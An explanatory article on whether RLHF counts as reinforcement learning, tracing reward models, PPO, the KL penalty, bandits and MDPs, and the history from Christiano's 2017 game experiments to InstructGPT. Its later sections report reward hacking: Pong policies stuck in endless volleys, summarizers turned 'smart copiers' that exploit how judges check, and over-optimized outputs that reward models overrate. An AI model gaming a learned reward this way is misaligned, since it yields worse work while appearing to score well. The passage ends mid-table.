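# Whether preference fine-tuning of language models is reinforcement learning in the full sense

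## What is in dispute, and how a language model is trained

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to give the answers people prefer. It is named after reinforcement learning (RL), which means learning by trial which actions earn the most reward. In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued in *RLHF is just barely RL* that the procedure hardly deserves that name. Practitioners concede much of this. Lambert (2026), who has trained many models this way, calls the implementation "very distinct from traditional RL" in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People disagree about how much the differences matter.

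Critics make three charges, and discussions often run them together:

1. The task has one step. The model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score, and there the episode ends. Nothing it writes changes the situation it faces next, whereas a move in a board game changes the board.
2. The reward is a learned imitation of human taste. In a game the rules settle who has won. In RLHF the score comes from a second neural network, which the developers have trained to predict which of two answers a person would choose.
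3. The training only reweights what the model could already do. It begins with a model that has absorbed an enormous amount of text and, on this view, makes some of that model's existing behaviour more frequent and some of it rarer.

Each objection can hold without the others. Researchers first developed RLHF on video games and simulated robots, where the reward was learned but the program took a long series of actions. A model trained on arithmetic problems with known answers takes a single step and receives an exact reward.

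Whether preference fine-tuning is RL in the full sense matters for forecasting what it can produce. RL has produced programs that surpass their teachers, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which became stronger than the best human Go players. A forecaster who classifies RLHF as RL may expect the same of chatbots, but the objections to that classification imply different limits. If the task has one step, the model gets no practice at acting, seeing what happens and correcting course. A learned reward limits how long training stays useful, since past some point the model can raise its score without improving its answers. And if training only reweights answers the model could already give, the starting model limits how good the result can be. These limits also have different remedies, so a forecast that treats "not real RL" as a single defect will go wrong when developers fix one and leave the rest.

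### Pretraining and example answers

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating these steps can produce a passage of any length.

In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, which number in the billions or more, to raise the probability it gives to the actual next token throughout a huge body of text. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

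This objective does not favour answering a question over continuing it. Lambert's lecture slides use the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old", which is the running example here. A model fresh from pretraining may well follow that prompt with a similar request, such as "Explain gravity to a 6-year-old", because web pages that contain one such request often contain several.

Supervised fine-tuning deals with this. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developers train the model on them with the same next-token method, counting only the answer's tokens. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT later followed with small changes. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage. For the moon prompt,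 a contractor would write a few sentences suitable for a child, and training would make the model more likely to produce those sentences.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers, which somebody has to write. It cannot mark a poor answer as poor or rank two decent ones. The resulting model is the starting point for the rest of training.

### Comparisons and the reward model

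Many qualities of an answer are easy for a person to judge but hard to write down as a rule, which is why comparisons are collected. Lambert gives two answers to the moon prompt. Answer A says that the Apollo program led to a lunar landing in 1969 and that astronauts descended in a spacecraft, gathered samples and returned to Earth. Answer B tells the child that people built a special rocket, and that two astronauts landed, walked about and came home safely. Both are accurate, but someone who keeps the audience in mind will choose B.

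Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, they usually had only one contractor judge each comparison. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a good part of the data reflects the individual contractor's taste.

The developers train the reward model on these comparisons. They take the starting model and replace its final layer, which turns the model's internal state into next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, the score. Training then pushes the score for B above the score for A. A gap of zero between the scores means a person is equally likely to prefer either answer, a gap of one means about a 73% chance that they would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of two means about 88%. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten to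 every score would not change these probabilities.

The reward model is trained so that it can score answers no person has read. Ouyang and colleagues found that theirs predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied its training data 72% of the time, and the choices of other contractors about 70% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another, so the reward model captured most of what was predictable in their choices. It still predicted the wrong answer in more than a quarter of the pairs, and the RL stage treats its scores as correct.

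A reward model can also learn preferences that nobody meant to teach it. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that too many factors were involved to say, and then listed possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging because they had told the contractors to favour answers that admit uncertainty.

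Developers can also use comparisons without a separate reward model or an RL stage. Direct preference optimization, for instance, adjusts the language model on the compared pairs themselves. "Preference fine-tuning" covers all these methods, including RLHF, which trains a reward model and then uses RL.

### The reinforcement learning stage

The vocabulary of RL fits a language model fairly easily. The policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation, is the language model. The situation is the prompt. A rollout is one attempt, from the prompt to the last token of the answer, and the reward is the number that the reward model assigns to that attempt.

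Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment", after the slot machine, where one pull doesn't affect the next. Their program draws a customer's prompt at random from a stock of 31,000, waits for the response, returns a reward without any person judging the response, and ends the episode. The objection that each episode has only one step therefore matches the developers' own description of their system in 2022.

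The policy learns through a policy-gradient method. Suppose it answers the moon prompt twice, writing A and then B, and the reward model gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1.5 (invented figures). The average is 1, so B did better than expected and A did worse. For each answer, the method calculates which small change to the parameters would make that answer more likely. It then moves the parameters in that direction for B and in the opposite direction for A, in proportion to each score's distance from the average. Repeated over many thousands of prompts, this shifts the model towards simple sentences and few dates whenever a prompt mentions a small child. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, does little more than this.

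The model is trained on its own attempts and a score for each, with no correct answers supplied, and for that reason the method belongs to RL however short the task is. This also gives some support to the reweighting charge, because a policy gradient can strengthen only what the policy happens to produce. If the model had never written anything like B, training could not have rewarded it. Whether this rules out new abilities is less clear. Changing the parameters in response to one answer also alters the model's answers to other prompts, and many small shifts may add up to behaviour that the starting model would practically never have shown.

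The reward model's scores are fairly reliable for answers that resemble the ones people compared, but unreliable for others. If a policy is trained long enough to raise its score without restraint, it will eventually produce strange text that the reward model overrates. From then on, the score rises while quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

The usual defence is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model and run each new answer through it. Where the policy gives a token a higher probability than the frozen copy does, they subtract an amount from the reward, scaled by a coefficient. Answer B loses little, since the starting model could easily have written it. For a run of gibberish that the starting model would almost never produce,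 the penalty is large enough to outweigh the high score.

The penalty also bears on the reweighting charge, because developers use it to keep the policy near the starting model. Even with the penalty, the RL stage in the InstructGPT experiments lowered results on several public tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues tried a heavier penalty, but it lowered reward and did not fully restore the reading results. Mixing some ordinary pretraining into the RL stage worked better, reversing most of the decline.

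InstructGPT used a policy-gradient method called proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed it for games and simulated robots in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, well before anyone used it on a chatbot. Generating rollouts takes a lot of computation, so it is useful to take several learning steps from each batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that generated the batch, and further steps on the old data often lead to what Schulman and colleagues call "destructively large policy updates".

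PPO compares the probability of each action under the policy being trained with its probability under the policy that produced the batch. Once the ratio of the two has moved about 20% in the direction the reward favors, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it, the latter negative because of a very low score on one task.

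PPO treats each token a language model writes as an action, so credit for the final score has to be divided among the tokens. Simple REINFORCE gives every token in the answer the same credit. PPO trains another network to estimate, after each token, the score the finished answer will get. If the estimate for answer B jumps when the special rocket appears, those words receive more of the credit. Training therefore uses four models: the policy, a frozen copy of the policy from before this training, the reward model and the estimator.

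PPO's limit and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but PPO's limit resets with every batch, whereas the KL penalty always measures the distance from the starting model. Many small steps can therefore still take the policy far from the starting model without exceeding PPO's limit.

Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, the pretrained model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3. Fine-tuning took far less computation than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and the RL stage took 60. A petaflop/s-day is the computation done in one day at a million billion operations a second.

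In its public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI suggested thinking of the procedure as one that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out by careful prompting. Its reason was that the procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining and so had little capacity to teach anything new. The developers themselves therefore made a version of the reweighting criticism. Their version depends on the amount of computation and data, which can be increased, whereas a critic who thinks the method itself can only reweight would expect the same limit at any scale.

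Training on verifiable rewards (RLVR), which spread after 2024, replaces the reward model with a check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution or running tests on code. The model still writes one answer and gets one score. In multi-turn training, often called agentic RL, the model acts, receives a response from an environment such as a computer terminal, and acts again, perhaps many times, before it gets its score.

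## What counted as reinforcement learning before language models

Researchers used "reinforcement learning" in both a wide and a narrow sense long before chatbots, and the field's standard textbook supports both. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) define the subject as learning what to do in each situation so as to maximize a numerical reward. Nobody tells the learner which actions to take, so it has to find the rewarding ones by trying them. In the "most interesting and challenging cases", an action affects the immediate reward, the next situation and, through it, every later reward. Sutton and Barto name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two most important distinguishing features of RL.

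Sutton's *Introduction* (1992), the opening article of a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, gives almost the same definition. Every case involves trial and error, but only the interesting and challenging ones involve delayed reward. This implies that some easier cases without delayed reward also count as reinforcement learning, which leaves room for disagreement.

### Scores instead of correct answers

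Reinforcement learning requires trial and error because its feedback is evaluative. Sutton and Barto distinguish evaluative feedback, which indicates how good the chosen action was, from instructive feedback, which gives the correct action whatever the learner chose. Supervised learning uses instructive feedback, such as a contractor's model answer to the moon prompt, which stays the same whatever the language model would have written.

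In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich illustrate evaluative feedback with a person looking for good mobile phone reception. The signal indicator shows how good the reception is where the caller is standing, but not where it is best or which way to walk. In their notation, the caller tries to find the location x with the highest signal strength R(x) without knowing the function R.

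A spot is also the best only in comparison with others, so the caller can't tell which of two spots has the better reception without trying both. Someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory, by contrast, can stop on seeing the name. Exploration therefore involves some worse reception even when it goes well. The caller learns by remembering which spot was better, and can go straight to it next time.

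A person searching for good reception doesn't change the reception elsewhere by standing in one place, so the search involves no delayed consequences. Barto and Dietterich still call it a simple form of RL. They also report that nearly all of machine-learning researchers' interest in RL is in tasks with a sequence of decisions.

### The problem and the methods

"Reinforcement learning" refers to a problem, a class of methods that work well on it, and the field that studies both. Sutton and Barto consider it essential to keep the three separate, and call the failure to distinguish problems from methods "the source of many confusions".

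A developer can apply an RL method to a task without delayed reward, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they ran PPO on their bandit environment. Barto and Dietterich describe the opposite mismatch, in which a program learns to steer a car by copying what an expert did at each recorded position on the road. The method is supervised learning, but steering has delayed consequences. Sooner or later the program makes a small mistake that puts the right-hand wheels off the road. The expert never drove there, so the program has no example to follow and may crash. Even a program that is right 99.99% of the time in the expert's own positions runs this risk. A program that learns by driving experiences the results of its own mistakes, and it can learn to avoid the edge of the lane because that position often leads to trouble.

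Preference fine-tuning can therefore count as reinforcement learning by its method but not by the problem it solves. People who call it RL because it uses PPO may be right, and so may those who object that it involves only a single step.

### The Markov decision process

Sutton and Barto formalize the problem as the control of a Markov decision process (MDP) that the learner knows only in part. An MDP has four elements:

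- a set of states, which are the situations the learner can be in;
- a set of actions available in each state;
- rewards, each of which is a single number;
- the dynamics, p(s′, r | s, a), which give the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r.

The learner observes the state and chooses an action, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the cycle repeats. "Markov" means that each state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

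One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and if the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. Recharging earns no immediate reward and is worthwhile only because it lets the robot keep searching.

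The learner's aim is to maximize the expected return, where the return is the total reward from some moment onwards and "expected" means averaged over chance. For a task that ends, such as a game, the return after step t is a plain sum up to the final step T:

G(t) = R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(T)

Some tasks have no natural end, and a plain sum could grow without limit. For these, Sutton and Barto multiply each later reward by a further factor of γ, the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1:

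G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

With a discount rate of γ, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call this learner "myopic".

The MDP framework is very flexible. A time step can be any stage of decision making, and an action can be a voltage sent to a motor, the decision to go to graduate school, or a mental act such as directing attention. A language model's answer fits easily, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Fitting the MDP form is therefore weak evidence that a task has the features that make RL hard, which depend on what the actions do.

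### Bandits, with and without a context

The simplest task in the textbook is the k-armed bandit, a slot machine with k levers. Each lever pays out at random around its own average, and the player wants to earn as much as possible over, say, 1,000 pulls. Pulling a lever doesn't affect the next pull. A doctor choosing among experimental treatments for a series of patients faces the same task.

Even here, a learner has to explore. Sutton and Barto tested simple strategies on 2,000 randomly generated ten-lever problems. A learner that always pulled the lever with the best average so far found the best lever in only about a third of them. Its average reward was about 1 per pull, compared with a best possible average of about 1.55. A few low rewards from the best lever early on could make the learner stop pulling it permanently. When the learner instead pulled a random lever one time in ten, it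 usually found the best one.

A contextual bandit adds a situation to respond to. Suppose the machine changes its payouts at random from pull to pull, and a coloured display shows which payouts are in force. In one of the book's exercises, two levers are worth 0.1 and 0.2 in half the rounds, and 0.9 and 0.8 in the other half. A player who can't tell the rounds apart averages 0.5 with either lever. A player who can tell them apart takes the second lever in the low-value rounds and the first in the high-value ones, and averages 0.55. That player has learned a policy, but the choice of lever still doesn't affect which colour comes up next.

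Sutton and Barto place contextual bandits between the plain bandit and what they call the "full reinforcement learning problem". In a contextual bandit, the learner needs a policy, as in the full problem, but each action affects only the immediate reward, as in the plain bandit. If actions can also affect the next situation, the task becomes the full problem. The boundary is less clear elsewhere in the book, where they introduce plain bandits as a special case of the RL problem with a single state.

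Other researchers classify the one-step task as RL without qualification. Strehl (2017) calls it "a specific instance of the reinforcement learning problem" in *Associative Reinforcement Learning*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining, and gives "one-step reinforcement learning" as a synonym. Solving it requires exploration and generalization (applying what was learned to new inputs), but not credit assignment over time (tracing a late reward back to an early action).

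Sutton and Barto note that Barto used "associative reinforcement learning" for the one-step task in a 1985 paper with Anandan, but that they now prefer to reserve the term for the full problem. Strehl's entry, published more than thirty years after that paper, still uses the term for the one-step task.

### A two-step example

An invented example shows what delayed reward adds. A learner starts in a front room, where it can either take a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or walk through a door for a reward of 0. The door leads to a back room with two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 10, the right one gives 0, and pressing either ends the episode.

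The best policy is to go through the door and press the left button, for a return of 0 + 10 = 10. With discounting, the return is 10γ, so the door is better than the immediate reward whenever γ is above 0.1.

A learner that credits each action only with the immediate reward will record an average of 1 for taking the reward in the front room and 0 for going through the door, however many episodes it plays. If it sometimes goes through the door at random, it will learn that the left button gives a reward of 10. But it credits the 10 entirely to the button, so it will still prefer the smaller reward in the front room.

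A learner that credits each action with the whole return does better. If it presses the buttons at random, the door leads to 10 half the time and averages 5, well above 1. But with twenty buttons, only one of which gives 10, the door would average 0.5 at first, which is worse than taking the 1. The learner would have to get better at choosing the right button before the door's average rose above 1, and it may settle on taking the 1 before then.

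This problem cannot arise in a contextual bandit. If the two rooms were contexts shown to the learner in random order, with the same actions and rewards, taking the reward of 1 in the front room would be correct, because walking through the door would not make the back room any more likely to come next.

A designer can, however, turn the example into a different task by offering whole plans as options. The options "take 1", "door, then left" and "door, then right" give rewards of 1, 10 and 0, which makes the task an ordinary three-lever bandit that is easy to solve. Choosing a whole plan in advance has no disadvantage here, because the learner finds out nothing in the back room that could change its plan.

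But suppose the button that gives the reward varies at random from one episode to the next, and a light in the back room shows which one it is. The best fixed plan now averages 5, while a learner that looks at the light before choosing gets 10 every time. A language model that writes an answer without interruption is like a learner with no light to look at. It chooses hundreds of tokens in sequence, but nothing outside it responds until the answer is complete. A task's horizon is therefore more usefully measured by the number of decisions at which the environment can respond, which may be far smaller than the number of actions.

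### REINFORCE and one-step tasks

REINFORCE, which language-model developers later adopted, comes from work on one-step tasks. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) deals with what Williams called immediate reinforcement, where the reward depends only on the latest input and output. It also assumes that the environment draws each input independently of what came before. These conditions describe a contextual bandit. Williams treated this as RL, which he described as ranging from function optimization to learning control. Sutton's *Introduction* presents Williams's theory of immediate reward and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which learned from delayed reward, as examples of then-current RL research.

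In REINFORCE, each parameter w of the network changes after every trial by

Δw = α(r − b) × ∂ln g/∂w

This is the update described earlier for the moon prompt, written in symbols. The reward is r, the baseline is b (the average score in that example), the probability the network gave to the output it produced is g, and the step size is α. Williams proved that, on average, these changes go in a direction that increases expected reward.

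Suppose a learner makes a single yes-or-no decision, choosing "yes" with probability p, and the reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". One version of REINFORCE with a baseline of zero raises p, on average, by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so the learner improves about 25 times more slowly when it rarely tries the better action, and at p = 0 it never improves.

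Williams made one exception to his restriction to immediate reward, which he called episodic REINFORCE. The network acts for a fixed number of steps and receives a single reward at the end, and the rule applies the same r − b to every step. In the two-room example, suppose the learner chooses at random in both rooms. Its average return is 3, from an even mix of 1 and 5. With that as the baseline, an episode that goes through the door and presses the left button returns 7 more than the baseline, so both choices get credit of 7. An episode that goes through the door and presses the right button returns 3 less, so both choices get −3. Going through the door was the correct choice, but the rule makes it less likely because of the button the learner pressed afterwards.

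Over many episodes the errors cancel, since going through the door averages 5 against the baseline of 3, but this takes time. Williams found the episodic version "especially slow", which did not surprise him given how it assigns credit. Estimating the value of each state, as PPO's extra network does, removes much of the noise. If the learner has estimated that the back room is worth 5 on average, it can credit the door with 5 − 3 = 2 whichever button it presses later, and then credit the left button with 5 and the right one with −5.

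### Five criteria

Barto and Dietterich close their chapter with the remark that researchers do not thoroughly agree on what distinguishes RL, and they doubt that definitive definitions would serve a useful purpose. A more practical course is to check a training procedure against several criteria separately. Five of them come up repeatedly in the dispute over language models:

1. Learning from evaluated trials: the learner acts, gets a score for what it did, and adjusts.
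2. Actions that change later situations.
3. Reward that comes from the environment, outside the learner's control.
4. Exploration beyond the starting behaviour.
5. Learning that continues in use.

All the definitions above require learning from evaluated trials. Training a model to copy example answers fails this test, however well it works.

Researchers disagree about whether RL requires actions that change later situations. Sutton and Barto require such actions for the full problem, writing that a learning agent must be able to affect the state of its environment. Strehl, Williams, and Barto and Dietterich all count tasks without them as RL. A critic who calls a one-step task "not really RL" is therefore using the narrower of two established senses.

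When Sutton and Barto say that reward comes from the environment, they count as environment whatever the learner cannot change arbitrarily, and they always place the reward there because it defines the task. The reward does not have to be natural or objective, as the result of a game is. An animal's rewards are external to the learner under this rule even though its own body computes them. The learner may even know exactly how the reward works, as someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. A reward model that developers keep frozen during training meets this requirement as well as the rules of chess do.

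Sutton and Barto warn that a reward must truly indicate what the designers want. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when that loses the game. By their definition it would still be doing RL, on a badly chosen task. Likewise, the objection that RLHF's reward is a learned imitation of human taste is a serious objection to the task, but these definitions give no reason for denying that RLHF is RL.

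These authors all require some kind of exploration. Williams considers search necessary to any RL algorithm and gets it from randomness in the learner's own outputs. Barto and Dietterich go furthest, requiring actions whose consequences the learner cannot foresee, "true leaps beyond the current knowledge base", although they allow a large amount of accumulated knowledge to guide the choice. Sutton and Barto also reject the idea that RL has to begin from a blank slate, and note that prior knowledge can be critical for efficient learning. A learner may therefore start with strong habits, and none of these authors specifies how far it has to move away from them. Their definitions can't settle the objection that preference fine-tuning only reweights existing behaviour.

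RL systems typically keep learning while in use, but this is not a requirement. Barto and Dietterich call learning during interaction the most conspicuous feature that "tends to be associated" with the field, and say that RL does not have separate phases for acquiring knowledge and using it. They include simulated learners in simulated environments, so practice before release can qualify. Sutton and Barto focus their book on methods that learn while interacting, but their noughts-and-crosses player can stop learning. After each move it adjusts its estimates of how good the positions are, and a step size controls how much they change. If the step size shrinks to zero at a suitable rate, the player arrives at the best play against a fixed opponent and stops learning. If it stays above zero, the player can keep up with an opponent who slowly changes style.

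## 2017 to 2022: learning from human preferences moves from games to text

What developers now call RLHF was first used on tasks that meet even the narrow definition of RL. Researchers had trained programs on people's ratings and rankings for years, mostly on small problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the idea up to deep RL, which trains neural networks on hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train programs on goals that people can recognize but can't easily write down, such as having a robot clean a table or scramble an egg. A reward formula based on the robot's sensor readings would capture egg-scrambling only roughly, and the robot would often learn to satisfy the formula without scrambling the egg properly. Demonstrations don't always help, because it is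 hard for a person to show a machine with many joints and a nonhuman body how to move.

A person could not rate everything the robot does over thousands of hours, so the team trained a reward predictor, an early form of reward model, on a small number of human judgements.

### Judging clips of a second or two

Three processes ran side by side:

1. The policy played an Atari video game or controlled a simulated robot. The predictor gave it a reward at every step, and a standard RL algorithm adjusted the policy to earn more.
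2. The program picked pairs of clips from the recordings, each one to two seconds long. A person chose the better clip, called the pair a tie, or marked it as impossible to compare.
3. Supervised learning adjusted the predictor to fit the person's choices.

The predictor learned by the same rule as InstructGPT's reward model, except that it added up its rewards over the steps of a clip:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(sum for clip 1) / [exp(sum for clip 1) + exp(sum for clip 2)]

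If clip 1 has the higher total predicted reward but the person picks clip 2, training lowers the rewards for the steps in clip 1 and raises those for the steps in clip 2. An Atari clip contains 25 steps, so it takes many comparisons to learn which moments people liked.

The instructions told contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip and not to worry about how the program had got into its situation. That left longer-term consequences to the RL algorithm, which had to do credit assignment over time, working out which earlier moves had led to the events people judged good. In the Atari games, the discount factor was 0.99 per step, with about 15 steps a second, so a reward ten seconds away still counted for about 22% of an immediate one.

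Christiano and colleagues adjusted the basic scheme by averaging the outputs of three predictors and assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. They also asked people to compare the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most, though on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

### Results in games and simulated robots

To find out how much the system could learn from the comparisons, the team hid the true reward from it and used that reward only to measure the result. They blanked out the score on the Atari screen. They also removed the signal that an episode had ended, because ending an episode whenever the robot fell over would reveal that falling is bad.

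On eight simulated robot tasks, RL with 700 human comparisons came close to RL on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also tested simulated comparisons, in which a program always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of those, training on the learned reward worked slightly better than training on the true one. The team suggests that the reward predictor assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes just before a reward, which makes learning easier.

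The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. With 3,300 simulated comparisons, the policy matched or nearly matched ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong. On Breakout and Space Invaders it improved a good deal but never matched it. With human comparisons, it failed to get past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, the policy trained on human comparisons scored higher than ordinary RL. A program that moves at random seldom overtakes another car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from, whereas the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

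These comparisons are rough because each result with human judges comes from a single run, while the alternatives are averaged over three or five runs, and because one of the researchers did the judging on two of the robot tasks. The saving in human effort is much less doubtful. People spent between 30 minutes and five hours per task and judged less than 1% of what the policy did. The team estimated the cost for an Atari game at about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage.

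The best-known result is a backflip by the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. There was no true reward to measure it against, because nobody had a formula for a backflip. The researchers compared 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and do it again. It took 800 comparisons to teach another robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a program to drive level with the other cars in Enduro. The evidence for all three behaviors is a set of videos.

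Each of these policies began as a network with random parameters, and the first clips that people compared showed it acting more or less at random. After enough rounds of small improvements, the robot could do a backflip, which its starting policy would practically never have produced. The objection that training only reweights what the model could already do therefore hardly applies to the backflip.

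The charge about the reward does apply, because the reward was learned. The team removed parts of the method one at a time, which showed how a learned reward can fail. In one variant they collected all the (simulated) comparisons before training the policy. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the early clips had not covered, and there the predictor captured only part of the true reward. In Pong the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. The team concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

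The environment, by contrast, was real in the sense that the rules of the game or the physics of the simulator determined what followed each action. In Pong, for example, the ball's return angle depended on where the paddle had been. Of the three charges against RLHF, only the one about learned reward applies to the 2017 system.

### Translation, summaries and chatbots

The one-step version came from machine translation. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) describes a program that proposes a translation and learns from a score for that one attempt, without being given a correct translation. The intended use was a service that adapts to its user. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) extended the method to neural networks,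 two months before the work on games and robots appeared.

Their system could not start from scratch, because a network that produces random words would almost never produce a translation worth rewarding. They first trained it in the ordinary way to translate European Parliament proceedings from French to English. They then moved it to news commentary and TED talks, where it produced one translation of each sentence and received one score. A program stood in for a user and computed the score from the translation's overlap with a hidden human translation.

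On BLEU, a standard measure of that overlap on a scale of 0 to 100, the system rose from 27.2 to 31.3 on news and from 24.4 to 30.2 on the talks. Further training on the correct news translations raised the news result to 33.3, so training on single scores achieved about two thirds of that gain. It also preserved more of the system's earlier performance. On parliamentary text, BLEU fell from 31.8 to 29.9, compared with 27.1 after training on the correct news translations.

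The news result took about 755,000 scored translations, more than any user would supply. The same obstacle had led Christiano and colleagues to use a reward predictor. Kreutzer and colleagues also noted that the earlier, simpler version of their method amounts to RL on an MDP with a single state.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) combined the learned reward with the one-step task. Christiano worked on this OpenAI project and on the two that followed. The results of all three are now of historical interest, since developers have long since replaced the models, but the method is still in use.

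The starting policy in 2019 was GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. In two of the tasks, it continued a passage from a novel, and people picked the happiest of four continuations in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. After the model was tuned on 5,000 such choices, judges preferred its continuations to the untuned model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

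Ziegler and colleagues faced the problem behind the endless Pong volleys, a policy that drifts to places where the reward model's scores mean little. To counter it, they kept collecting judgements, retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, and applied the KL penalty. The penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent, because the judges were asked only about mood or description. Without it, a policy rewarded for positive sentiment produced strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily". The team also pointed out that the best possible policy under the penalty is the starting model reweighted by reward, a result that critics of RLHF later built on.

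Refreshing the reward model made no difference on the two style tasks, but it did for summaries, where the team collected 60,000 judgements. On Reddit posts, judges preferred the policy trained with the refreshed reward model to the one trained with the frozen one 64% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 71%).

The summaries showed a risk of learned rewards, because the reward model had learned what the judges rewarded, which was different from what the researchers meant by a good summary. The tuned models became what the researchers called "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, skipping greetings and other preamble. Judges preferred the copied sentences to summaries by people 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even more. Copying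 did help accuracy. Of the Reddit summaries that the researchers checked, 26 of 30 were accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model that had learned by imitating human summaries. But judges can also check quickly for copied text, and the researchers suspected that they had relied on doing so.

A programming mistake in the project showed how far the method could push a language model. It flipped the sign of the reward, which trained the policy to produce the text people liked least. The text stayed fluent because the mistake also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The instructions had told judges to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the run had finished.

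Collecting human judgements throughout a training run proved difficult. A fault in any one part stopped the whole process, and by the time Ziegler and colleagues identified a careless judge, the reward model had already trained on some of that judge's answers. They recommended collecting judgements in large batches between runs.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed that advice and supervised their judges closely. They collected about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries and trained four successive versions of the reward model, each on all the comparisons collected so far. They then used the reward model to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Judges preferred its summaries 61% of the time to the ones the Reddit users had written, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that was trained only to imitate human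 summaries.

The team also measured over-optimization. They trained policies against one reward model to varying degrees and asked people to judge the results. Light training improved the summaries, but harder training made them worse. At the most extreme levels of training, the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

The strength of the KL penalty determined how far the policy moved from the starting model. The distance was 3.8 with a coefficient of 0.10 and 19 with a coefficient of 0.05. These distances are in natural-log units, so a typical summary was about 45 times as probable under the tuned policy as under the starting model in the first case, and about 180 million times as probable in the second. Such large ratios do not necessarily mean that the policy learned anything new. A starting model spreads its probability over an enormous number of wordings,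 so a policy that merely settles on a few of them will show a large ratio.

Ouyang and colleagues then used the recipe to train InstructGPT on the range of tasks customers requested. Most of the comparisons they used were between answers from supervised models, with a smaller number from policies already trained with RL. When a task required the model to stick to a given text, it made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It could also follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do these things too, but only with more careful prompting, which fits OpenAI's view that the training mostly unlocked abilities the model already had.

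### What changed on the way to text

The five systems compare as follows.

| | Christiano and colleagues, games and robots | Kreutzer and colleagues, translation | Ziegler and colleagues, style and summaries | Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random network | Translation model trained on parliamentary text | GPT-2 | GPT-3-style model, tuned on human summaries | GPT-3, tuned on contractors' answers |
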